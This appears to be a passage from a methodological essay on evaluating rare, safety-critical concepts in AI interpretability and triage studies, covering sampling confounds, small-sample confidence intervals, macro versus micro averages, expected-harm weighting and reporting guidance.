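A probe could probably tell from the text whether a message came from a real patient or was written by a doctor. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, compared 2,000 real Medicaid messages with 41 cases written by doctors. Colloquialisms appeared in 59% of the real messages but only 20% of the written cases. The real messages were also easier to read and shorter, averaging 28 words compared with 39. On the real messages, none of the tools tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and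 GPT-5.5, could both find 80% of the hazards and leave 80% of the harmless messages unflagged. The best balanced single tool managed about 59% on each.

The probe's results at different layers are also consistent with it relying heavily on wording. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, and more than 20 further layers added less than 0.02. Wording can be a legitimate sign of a hazard, since people with chest pain tend to mention it. But wording can also reveal whether a doctor or a patient wrote the message, and the pooled score doesn't separate signs of a hazard from signs of authorship.

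The same problem could have affected the choice of SAE latents. Basu and colleagues identified 3,695 latents, nearly a quarter of the dictionary, whose activity differed between hazards and harmless cases. Because 92% of the hazards were written cases and 73% of the harmless cases were real messages, a latent for formal medical prose would pass this test even if it didn't represent danger. If some of the 20 clamped latents were of this kind, clamping them would be unlikely to help Qwen find hazards, even if the intervention worked perfectly. Comparing hazards with harmless cases within each half would remove this effect.

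### The same effect in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861.

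A classifier trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on one hospital's X-rays and 0.733 on the other's. A doctor would care about the separate scores, because doctors always compare patients within one hospital. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the classifier scored 0.815.

Zech and colleagues also tested whether a separate classifier could tell which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. To isolate the effect of prevalence, they built training sets with the same number of patients from each hospital and the same overall share of pneumonia, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Classifiers trained with roughly ten times as much pneumonia at one hospital as at the other scored higher on new pooled data than those trained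 with equal prevalence, but they did not score higher on X-rays from Indiana.

The X-ray experiment shows that a classifier can learn to exploit a difference in prevalence, which raises its pooled score. It doesn't prove that the triage probe did the same. The probe's AUROC on written cases must be about 0.92 or higher, so its score depends less on the source than the X-ray classifier's did. On the real messages, the probe's score could still drop as much as the X-ray classifier's did.

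### Categories with two cases

Pooling also hides differences within the written half, where the 18 hazard categories range from two to 16 cases. Suicide risk, cardiac emergencies and poisoning from over-the-counter drugs have two cases each. If a model went from finding all six of these cases to missing them all, its recall across the 132 hazards would fall by only 4.5 percentage points. A reader could easily overlook that drop or attribute it to chance.

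Basu and colleagues published results by category only for Steerling without intervention. It found both cases in each of the three smallest categories, but none of the ten medication reconciliation cases (which concern conflicts between lists of a patient's medicines), none of the four child overdoses and none of the three neurological emergencies. The overall recall of about 36% does not show these complete misses, two of which were in categories that can be fatal within hours. The category figures need some caution because they add up to 51 hazards found, while the main table gives 47 for the same cases.

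A macro average over the categories would not reliably fix this, because a few cases can change it substantially. Calculated from the category table, Steerling's micro recall is 39% and its macro recall is 45%. The macro average is higher mainly because of the six cases in the three smallest categories. If Steerling had missed them, micro recall would fall to 34%, while macro recall would fall to 28%.

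The paper gives no results by category for Qwen or for any intervention. Setting Steerling's hazard concepts to 0 made it miss 25 of the 47 cases it had correctly detected, and both suicide-risk cases could be among them. Steerling had already found both, so there were no missed suicide-risk cases to correct, and the correction rate for that category is undefined. With a 24% correction rate, the intervention on Qwen could have corrected every suicide-risk case that Qwen missed, or none.

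A perfect result on two suicide-risk cases would be weak evidence about the whole category, because small changes in a message can change the response completely. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested a case in which a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner linking to a crisis line in all 16 responses when the case left out normal examination and test results, and in none of 16 when it included them. Across 14 versions of suicide-related cases, the banner appeared for only four, and it was absent from all 160 responses to the other ten. A test set with two cases drawn from those four would have given ChatGPT Health a perfect score.

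## How many examples does a rare concept need?

The number depends on the claim. Five cases can be enough to show that a method fails on a concept, but showing that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 cases with no failures. Test sets often have far fewer cases of a rare concept. The triage experiment, for example, had two suicide-risk cases.

### Intervals for a handful of cases

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The most common formula is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of cases. This formula is unreliable in small samples. For a result of 0 out of 5, the interval has no width, and for 4 out of 5 it runs from 45% to 115%.

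The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true rate p for which the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from p instead of p̂. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 out of 2, the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + z²) = 2/5.84, or 34%.

| Result | Measured rate | Wilson interval |
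|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% to 100% |
| 0 of 5 (method X on self-harm) | 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 4 of 5 (method Y on self-harm) | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76% to 83% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared types of interval on simulated test sets of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the common formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test cases, were also too narrow. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian interval for 0 out of 5 is 0.4% to 46%, close to Wilson's.

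The intervals for X and Y overlap slightly, but both methods were tested on the same five self-harm errors, so a paired comparison is more informative. Y repaired four errors that X did not, and X repaired none that Y missed. If the methods were equally good, all four differences would favor the same method with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. Even if all five errors had favored the same method, the probability would be 6.25%, so no result on a five-case concept can reach the usual 5% threshold in this test.

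The same five cases are still strong evidence that X's repair rate for self-harm is below its overall rate of 93%. If it were also 93%, the probability of X failing on all five would be 0.07⁵, less than two in a million. A small sample can reveal a large failure even though it gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

In the triage results, Qwen found 3 of the 12 hazards in real messages, a recall of 25% with a confidence interval of 9% to 53%. Its recall on the written cases was 47%, which is within that interval, so the apparent drop on real messages could be chance.

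### Zero failures and the rule of three

If a method's true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n when n is at least about 30. This is the rule of three. No failures in 30 trials still allows a failure rate of about 10%, and no failures in 300 allows about 1%. (Wilson's upper limit is a little higher, about 3.8/n, because it belongs to a two-sided interval.)

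Finding enough examples of a rare concept can require reading a lot of text. If one message in 1,000 mentions self-harm, finding 300 naturally occurring cases means reading about 300,000 messages, or about 30 million if the rate is one in 100,000.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested models on 300 patient messages, 26 of which were emergencies. The four leading language models never rated an emergency two or more levels too low, and the paper reports a bootstrap interval of 0 to 0 for this error rate. The bootstrap can't give any other interval here, because resampling 26 cases without a failure always produces zero failures. The Wilson interval is 0% to 13%, so the true rate could be as high as one in eight. Zhou and Li warn that the zero does not guarantee safety.

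### The standard error of a macro average

A macro average gives a five-case concept the same weight as a 900-case concept, so it takes on much of the rare concept's noise. A repair rate r_c measured on n_c independent errors has variance r_c(1 − r_c)/n_c. For K concepts and N errors in total, the standard errors are

macro: (1/K) · √(Σ r_c(1 − r_c)/n_c)

micro: (1/N) · √(Σ n_c · r_c(1 − r_c))

Method Y has a macro average of 82.5%, with a standard error of 5.3 points, and a micro average of 84.9%, with a standard error of 1.1 points.

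| Concept | Errors | Y repairs | Share of macro variance | Share of micro variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 900 | 85% | 0.3% | 89.5% |
| Refills | 80 | 85% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Drug interactions | 15 | 80% | 24.0% | 1.9% |
| Self-harm | 5 | 80% | 72.1% | 0.6% |

The table also shows where extra cases would help. If the repair rates stayed the same, 45 more self-harm errors would cut the standard error of the macro average from 5.3 to 3.1 points, while 45 more appointment errors would leave it at 5.3.

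The formula makes X's score look more precise than Y's because X's measured rate of 0% on self-harm contributes no variance. X's standard error is 2.7 points by this formula, but about 4.1 points using the Bayesian variance for self-harm. The standard error of the difference is then about 6.7 points if the two results are independent, and Y's 31-point lead on the macro average is more than four times that. So the four concepts together show a clear difference between X and Y, although the self-harm cases alone do not.

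An interval for an average over concepts doesn't apply to any single concept. Jin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.97 to 1.06 for their mean steering score of 1.015. Each concept had only ten prompts, so its own score is much less certain than the mean.

### Why the lowest score looks worse than the truth

The lowest of many noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. Suppose a method has a true recall of 80% on each of 100 concepts, and the test set has ten cases of each. The lowest measured recall will be about 45% on average, even though no concept is harder than any other. With 100 cases of each concept, it will be about 70%.

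When concepts are ranked by score, those with the fewest cases tend to land at both the top and the bottom. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, found this pattern in death rates for 152 English hospital trusts. Trusts with fewer than 65,000 admissions were 45% of all trusts but filled 13 of the 20 places in the lists of the ten best and ten worst. None of the 27 largest trusts, which had at least 110,000 admissions each, appeared in either list.

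In the same way, a list of the concepts a method handles worst could contain mostly rare ones, even if rarity didn't affect the method. Researchers who suspect that rarity causes failure should therefore check whether rare concepts are also overrepresented among the best scores.

Testing many concepts also produces false alarms. If researchers test 100 concepts on which a method works normally, each at the 5% level, they should expect about five false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 99.4% if the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real failures harder to detect. Under this correction, with five cases per concept and a normal recall of 80%, a method that missed four cases would not raise an alarm; it would have to miss all five.

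Naming a few safety-relevant concepts before the test avoids most of this loss. Another option is to retest the lowest-scoring concepts on new cases, because choosing them for their low scores doesn't bias the new scores. That requires a second set of cases, which may not exist for a rare concept.

### Collecting more cases

Researchers can save reading time by searching where the concept is likely to occur. Zhou and Li began with 110,163 messages and scored each one for emergency keywords and for phrases in the doctor's reply that told the patient to get urgent help. They used these scores to choose 1,040 messages, then drew their test set from those. Emergencies still made up only 8.7% of the test set. This approach is also more likely to find emergencies described in the expected words.

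Reweighting can correct for a search that favours some cases, as long as every kind of case had some chance of selection. Suppose a health service has a million messages, 10,000 of which contain a keyword linked to self-harm. Researchers label 500 of the messages that contain a keyword and find 50 about self-harm. They label 500 of the messages that don't and find one. A probe detects 45 of the 50 but misses the one without a keyword, so its recall on the labelled cases is 45 out of 51, or 88%.

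Each labelled message with a keyword represents 20 messages in the full collection, while each one without represents 1,980. The weighted recall is therefore

(45 × 20) / (50 × 20 + 1 × 1,980) = 30%

If the researchers hadn't happened to pick that one message, their estimate would have been 90%. A common measure of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each case's weight, comes to 2.3 here, so the 51 cases are about as informative as two or three equally weighted ones.

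Precision estimates are just as fragile when researchers reweight a balanced test set to match the prevalence in use. Suppose a probe for mentions of self-harm has 95% recall and raises no false alarms on 500 harmless messages. Its measured precision is 100% at any prevalence. But by the rule of three, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.6%. If one message in 1,000 mentions self-harm, precision could then be as low as 14%.

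### Why generated cases may be easier

Language models can easily write hundreds of self-harm messages. But because the instructions name the concept, the messages are likely to express it clearly, while real patients may hint at it or leave out important details. The label also comes from the instructions, so nobody has to decide whether an ambiguous message counts.

Zhou and Li show that clear cases can be much easier to label. They compared labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final human labels using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ was 0.35 on the test set and 0.86 on 40 messages chosen as clear examples for prompts. This is only indirect evidence about generated text, because all the messages were real and Sonnet's own confidence helped determine which ones counted as clear.

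Generated sets can also leave out the most dangerous cases. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Grok-3 to reword 313 harmful requests, and it refused four related to biosecurity. Variety matters because rewording a question can make a harmful answer much more likely. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

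Many generated cases may be close copies of each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied maths problems made by filling in templates. When a test had 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

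If each template supplies V cases and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same template, n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (V − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths problems. If generated self-harm messages were as similar, 50 messages from five templates would be worth only six or seven independent ones. The correlation can be much lower, however. For programming tasks from the same software project, it was typically about 0.04.

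Researchers can decide how many cases to use as they test. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends drawing more samples until the uncertainty interval is as narrow as planned, so most of the effort would go to the concepts with the least certain scores. But cases generated from the same few templates would narrow the calculated interval without adding much information, so generated cases are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur in real use.

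### Borrowing strength between concepts

A hierarchical model estimates all the concepts together and uses the common ones to steady the scores of the rare ones. In a simple version, a concept with k successes in n cases has an adjusted rate of

(k + mμ) / (n + m)

where μ is the average rate across concepts and m says how many imaginary cases at that average to add. The model estimates both from the data, and m is larger when concepts differ less from one another.

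This usually makes estimates for rare concepts more accurate and needs no new data, but it can also hide a failure. If μ is 90% and m is 20, Y's result of 4 out of 5 becomes 88%. X repaired none of the 5 self-harm errors, yet its adjusted score is still 72%. If X had repaired none out of 50, its adjusted score would be 26%.

The same tradeoff arises in hospital statistics. *Association Between Spending and Survival of Chronic Heart Failure* uses the formula from Hospital Compare, a US government programme, which pulls hospitals' death rates towards the overall average because rates from small samples are unstable. But this adjustment makes small hospitals look safer than they are when their death rates really are higher. *Hospital Surgical Volume and Regional Disparities in Congenital Heart Surgery Outcomes* examined heart operations in Korea. In the highest-risk group, 23.2% of patients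 died within 30 days at hospitals with at most 17 operations a year, compared with 4.6% at busier ones.

A better model pulls each small hospital's rate towards the average for small hospitals, or each rare concept's rate towards the average for rare concepts. This preserves a difference between rare and common concepts, but it can still hide a failure on one rare concept among many. Printing the raw counts beside the adjusted rates lets readers see that X repaired none of the five.

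### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Some failures are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) call this problem low probability estimation and test methods for it on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they had to run small models on more than 4 billion random inputs. The tested methods estimate how often a model produces a certain output, so they could measure a steered model's failures but not a probe's recall.

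One approach, importance sampling, draws samples from a distribution q in which the rare output is more common, then weights each sample x by how likely it was under the original distribution p:

probability = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if x has the property, otherwise 0]

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from altered versions of it that give them more often. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

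Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, always choosing the most likely next word, and gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

The comparison is least reliable for the rarest answers, because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples. If one of those samples is harmful, the Wilson interval for the harmful-answer rate is roughly 0.2 to 5.7 per 10,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested their method on events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million in their simplest setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model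 GPT-2, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

Rare-event methods can also wrongly give estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that methods that search for inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs. The best of the other methods depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. A method that tended to overestimate did better under a heavy penalty, which may suit a safety audit.

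*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest risk from any single query among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Each forecast extrapolates from the ten riskiest queries in the sample, so it depends heavily on which queries the sample includes. It also assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test.

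Estimates of how often answers are harmful also depend on the judge's accuracy. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges and acknowledge that these judges make mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful but the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, the estimated rate will be about 11 times too high, no matter how many samples the researchers draw.

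## Which summary should a report give?

A macro average can hide complete failures even when every concept has plenty of test cases. Suppose a method scores 95% on 97 everyday concepts and 0% on three dangerous ones. Its macro average is 92.15%, because the three dangerous concepts have only 3% of the weight. Raising the everyday concepts from 95% to 98% would add 2.91 points to that average, slightly more than raising the dangerous ones from 0% to 95% (2.85 points).

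A plain mean lets gains in one place make up for failures in another. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the plain mean as the default in well-known collections of language-model tests such as GLUE and MMLU, despite years of criticism. If a model's mean over m tasks is Δ points below the leader's, its developer has to gain m·Δ points in total to match it, and those points can come from any of the tasks.

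### The concept list sets the weights

A macro average also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the concepts. Methods X and Y from the earlier example have macro averages of 51.25% and 82.5% over four concepts. If the evaluator split appointments into ten concepts (bookings, cancellations, reminders and so on), each with the same repair rates as before, X would score 81.5% and Y 84.2%. With 14 or more pieces, X would be ahead, even though neither method's repairs would have changed. The micro average would stay the same however the concepts were split, because it pools all the errors before calculating the repair rate.

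Overlapping tasks affect real rankings too. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of language models on six benchmarks, two of which gave nearly the same information. Removing one of the two dropped the leading model to fourth, although nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. Moderate random changes to the benchmarks' weights produced a different leader 19% of the time.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes that similar tasks should share their weight. In the simplest case, the ten appointment concepts would split the one quarter of the weight that appointments had before, and X would be back at 51.25%. Concepts that are similar but not identical are harder to weight. Ideally, symmetric tasks would get equal weights, near-copies would get nearly equal weights, and adding a near-copy would leave its group's total weight almost unchanged.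 Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that no rule can do all three, so they relax the last. The evaluator also has to supply a measure of how similar two tasks are. Sharing weight makes a macro average harder to manipulate, but a harmless concept unlike any other can still count as much as self-harm.

### Scores for the weakest concepts

Another approach is to report only the concepts on which a method does worst. Let r₍₁₎ be the lowest score of any concept, r₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. Then

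worst-concept score = r₍₁₎

mean of the lowest k = (r₍₁₎ + r₍₂₎ + … + r₍ₖ₎) / k

In the example with 100 concepts, the worst-concept score is 0%, which exposes the failure immediately. The mean of the lowest five is 38% and the mean of the lowest ten is 66.5%. At k = 100 it becomes the macro average, so the evaluator should choose k before seeing the results. (Tilted risk minimisation applies a smooth version of this idea to training.)

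A worst-concept score doesn't depend on how common a concept is, and adding an exact copy of a concept leaves it unchanged. But it can be the same whether a method fails on one concept or fifty. It also doesn't reflect how much a failure matters, so a method that misses only purple underparts on birds scores 0%, the same as one that misses only self-harm. When there are many concepts and few cases of each, chance also biases the lowest score downwards. If the evaluator names the critical concepts in advance and calculates the score only over those, harmless concepts no longer affect it and the bias is smaller.

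### A minimum for each critical concept

Under a minimum requirement, high scores on other concepts can't make up for a score below the minimum on a critical one. The evaluator chooses a minimum m_c for each critical concept c and accepts a method only if r_c ≥ m_c for all of them. Fazilati and colleagues take a similar position on diagnostic software. Where poor performance on any single class is unacceptable, they don't consider a model robust if it does badly on a rare class, however high its average.

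Because measured scores are uncertain, a test can have three outcomes. A method passes if its whole confidence interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is undecided. The table shows the outcomes for the two rarest concepts in the example, using a minimum repair rate of 50% and 95% Wilson intervals.

| Concept | Errors | X repairs | Y repairs | X against 50% | Y against 50% |
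|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 900 | 95% (93–96%) | 85% (83–87%) | no minimum | no minimum |
| Refills | 80 | 90% (81–95%) | 85% (76–91%) | no minimum | no minimum |
| Drug interactions | 15 | 20% (7–45%) | 80% (55–93%) | fails | passes |
| Self-harm | 5 | 0% (0–43%) | 80% (38–96%) | fails | undecided |

Y repairs the same share of errors for both critical concepts, but five self-harm errors are too few to show that it meets even this low minimum. Stricter minimums need more cases. For example, a probe would have to detect 73 out of 73 cases to show a recall of at least 95%.

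A minimum for recall needs a limit on false alarms too, since a probe that flags everything has a recall of 100%. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022), a guide to choosing scores for biomedical image analysis, describes one way to combine the two. The evaluator sets the cut-off so that recall reaches a target such as 95%, then reports the share of negative cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged. The evaluator must set the cut-off on data separate from the test data, or the result will look better than it is.

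Minimum requirements don't rank methods that all pass or all fail. They also give a method just below the minimum the same verdict as one that never works. Ranking methods requires some way to compare different errors.

### Expected harm

Expected harm adds up the misses for all concepts, counting each according to how bad it is:

expected harm = Σ f_c · h_c · (1 − r_c)

Here f_c is how often concept c comes up in use, h_c is its harm weight and 1 − r_c is the miss rate. For interventions such as X and Y, f_c is the frequency of errors on the concept and r_c is the repair rate. Qiang and colleagues use explicit weights of this kind when they penalise under-triage more than over-triage.

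Per 1,000 errors, X leaves 45 appointment errors, 8 refill errors, 12 drug-interaction errors and 5 self-harm errors unrepaired. Y leaves 135, 12, 3 and 1. If an error on either of the two common concepts has a harm weight of 1 and an error on either of the two rare ones has a weight of w, the totals are

X: 53 + 17w

Y: 147 + 4w

The totals are equal when 13w = 94, or w ≈ 7.2. Y is therefore better if an unrepaired error on drug interactions or self-harm is more than about seven times as bad as one on appointments or refills, and X is better if it is less. The choice of summary decides which method comes out ahead:

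| Summary | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro average | 93.0% | 84.9% | X |
| Macro average | 51.25% | 82.5% | Y |
| Worst-concept score | 0% | 80% | Y |
| Mean of the lowest two | 10% | 80% | Y |
| Expected harm, w = 1 (lower is better) | 70 | 151 | X |
| Expected harm, w = 10 (lower is better) | 223 | 187 | Y |

The two rare concepts can have different weights. If drug interactions have weight a and self-harm has weight s, Y is better whenever 9a + 4s is more than 94. Someone who considers drug-interaction errors no worse than appointment errors would prefer Y only if s were above 21. People who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on the method if their weights all put 9a + 4s above 94 or all put it below.

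How often errors occur matters as much as how harmful they are. If errors on the two rare concepts were ten times rarer in use than in the test set, the break-even value of w would rise from 7.2 to 72. Uncertainty about the self-harm results matters less. Even if the true repair rates for self-harm were at the top of X's interval and the bottom of Y's, Y would be better once w exceeded about 11, because the drug-interaction errors also favour Y.

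This formula counts only misses. Ferrer recommends a more general version, expected cost, in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022):

expected cost = Σ_i Σ_j c_ij · P_i · R_ij

P_i is the share of cases in class i, R_ij is the share of those cases that get answer j, and c_ij is the penalty for that answer, including when it is a false alarm. For an intervention, evaluators should also count the correct answers it breaks.

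Ferrer also suggests dividing the expected cost by that of the best constant answer, the one a system could give without reading the case. A result above 1 means that the system is worse than that constant answer. On the 200 real patient messages in the triage experiment by Basu and colleagues, Qwen missed 9 of 12 hazards and raised 18 false alarms. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the total is 9k + 18. Calling every message harmless would cost 12k, and flagging every message would cost 188. Qwen beats both only if k is between 6 and about 19. A health service that considered a missed hazard 50 times as bad as a false alarm would do better to have staff read every message. (With only 12 hazards, both limits are rough.)

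Expected harm is less helpful when nobody can estimate its inputs. If a concept's frequency and harm weight could each be ten times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 100 either way, and a single guess could decide how the methods rank. Because expected harm is a sum, gains on one concept can also offset failures on another. At w = 10, repairing ten more appointment errors makes up for leaving one self-harm error unrepaired. An evaluator who rejects that tradeoff should set a minimum requirement for self-harm and compare expected harm only among the methods that meet it.

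### When the micro average is right

A micro average ranks methods by expected harm if every error does equal harm and the test set has the same mix of cases as real use. Both conditions can hold. Suppose staff at the health service check every reply and spend five minutes correcting each wrong one. X leaves 70 errors per 1,000 replies and Y leaves 151, so correcting X's errors takes less than half as long as correcting Y's. Ranking by macro average would put Y first, which is the wrong choice for this purpose.

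Maier-Hein and colleagues describe a similar case where one class is far more common than the others but the user cares about the overall error rate. The common class should then contribute more to the score. The micro average is also more precise than the macro average when some concepts have few cases.

It is easy to overlook the condition that the test set matches real use. If self-harm errors are ten times as common in the test set as in use, relative to the other errors, the micro average in effect gives each one a harm weight of 10. Researchers often add rare cases to a test set to get more reliable results, but this also changes the micro average. To correct for this with Ferrer's formula, an evaluator can measure the error rates R_ij on the test set and replace the shares P_i with those expected in use. This assumes that the error rates stay the same in use.

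### Are harm weights arbitrary?

One objection to reporting expected harm is that nobody can say whether missing a self-harm message is 10 or 1,000 times as bad as mishandling an appointment. Any ratio would be somewhat arbitrary, and an average seems more neutral.

But averages imply weights too. Ferrer shows that the ordinary error rate is an expected cost that weights all errors equally. The balanced error rate, which is one minus macro recall, is an expected cost that gives an error on class i a weight of 1/(K · P_i), where K is the number of classes and P_i is the frequency of class i. This implies that the harm of an error is inversely proportional to the frequency of its class. In the example of X and Y, the macro average implies that an unrepaired self-harm error is 180 times as bad as an unrepaired appointment error, and a drug-interaction error 60 times as bad. If self-harm errors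 became half as common, the implied harm of each would double, even though the actual harm to each patient would be the same.

Scores for yes-or-no detection also implicitly weight misses against false alarms. *A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (2014) finds that accuracy weights the two equally, however rare the true cases are. Ferrer points out that when two systems make the same number of errors on the same data, F1 favours the one that flags more cases. With 100 true cases, a detector with 20 misses and no false alarms has an F1 of 0.89, while one with 20 false alarms and no misses has an F1 of 0.91. An evaluator who considers misses worse can state that directly by giving them more weight in an expected cost.

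This answers the claim that averages are neutral, but it doesn't show that anyone's chosen weights are right. Explicit weights are also open to abuse. After seeing the results, a researcher who prefers X could set w to 5, and one who prefers Y could set it to 10. Micro and macro averages leave less room for such choices. The best protection is to fix the weights before the test, with people who know the consequences of each error, and to publish the break-even value so that readers can judge for themselves. Organisers of shared tests can also set the weights for everyone. Ferrer notes that expected cost is already standard in speaker and language recognition, including in the regular evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST.

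Weights chosen by experts can still produce a bad score if the formula that uses them is flawed. PhysioNet's 2020–21 competition on heart recordings used a matrix of weights to give partial credit for some wrong diagnoses. Saha and colleagues found a problem in how the organisers scaled the result. For a recording labelled with normal rhythm and two heart conditions, a system that named only one of the conditions could score lower than one that reported only normal rhythm. Working through a few simple cases by hand would reveal this kind of flaw.

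When nobody can estimate how serious each kind of error is, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend assessing the classes separately. This is better than inventing weights, and readers can still apply their own if the report includes the counts.

### What to report, in order

Medical researchers have written detailed reporting guidance. Metrics Reloaded comes from a group of 73 experts. In the final vote, at most 7% of them disagreed with any of its ten main components. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a minimum checklist for studies of diagnostic AI, developed with more than 240 people. Both are based on expert consensus, and Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to prove that one set of scores is better than another. Neither guide is specifically about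 interpretability, but most of the steps below have a counterpart in one or both.

Evaluators should fix the list of concepts before running the method. The list should come from outside the method under test, so that a concept for which an SAE has no latent counts as a failure instead of being left out. At this stage, they should also name the critical concepts, set the minimums and harm weights, and decide how to treat overlapping concepts. Under the STARD-AI checklist, authors should distinguish cut-offs and some analyses that they planned in advance from exploratory ones. The same distinction would help readers of an interpretability paper, since researchers who add a concept after seeing the results may have chosen it because the method did well on it.

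For each concept, a report should also give the number of test cases with and without it, its prevalence in use and, if known, its frequency in the training data. Cases from different sources need separate counts, as the written and real messages in the triage experiment showed. The STARD-AI checklist also asks for the planned sample size, the range of severity among true cases, and whether the data match the population in which people will use the system. For self-harm, a range of severity could separate outright statements from hints. Researchers can still leave items blank, as in one completed checklist submitted with a preprint, which has nothing on the lines for sample size and error analysis.

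The report should also state what it counts as a case. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* describes an algorithm that finds nearly all the diseased voxels (the small cubes that make up a 3D scan) but misses whole lesions. If one lesion has 9,800 voxels and four others have 50 each, finding only the large one gives a recall of 98% by voxel but 20% by lesion. Counting tokens instead of messages can likewise hide a failure to detect short mentions of self-harm.

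The main result should be a table with a row for each concept, showing the four counts, recall, precision and confidence intervals. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend separate results for each class because a single score for all classes can hide poor performance on some of them. They also recommend confidence intervals for every score. When one image can have several labels, they treat each label as its own yes-or-no problem, which also suits messages that mention several concepts. A printed table is impractical for a model like Steerling-8B, which has more than 33,000 concepts, so researchers can publish the full table as a data file and print the rows for the critical concepts.

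For interventions, the table should also include the correction rate with the number of errors it is based on, and the disruption rate with the number of correct answers. Those correct answers should include cases without the concept, so that new false alarms count. Researchers need to run a random intervention of the same strength and repeat the test with no intervention. In the triage experiment, setting random concepts to zero corrected more of the missed hazards than Steerling's intervention did. Without that control, a reader could have mistaken Steerling's corrections for a partial success.

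The report should give the micro and macro averages only after that, with the formula for macro F1 and the rule for undefined scores. Averages are useful for comparison with earlier papers. *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, a later article about Metrics Reloaded, repeats the Metrics Reloaded advice against relying on a single score and notes that clinicians often prefer simple measures, such as liver volume. A health service might likewise find it more useful to know how many self-harm messages a method would miss each month. If the harm weights have a reasonable basis, the report should also include expected harm and its break-even value here.

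Finally, the abstract should name the critical concepts and give the conclusion for each, since many readers will read only the abstract. For Y, it could say that the method repaired 84.9% of all errors and met the 50% minimum for drug interactions, but that five errors were too few to tell whether it met the minimum for self-harm.
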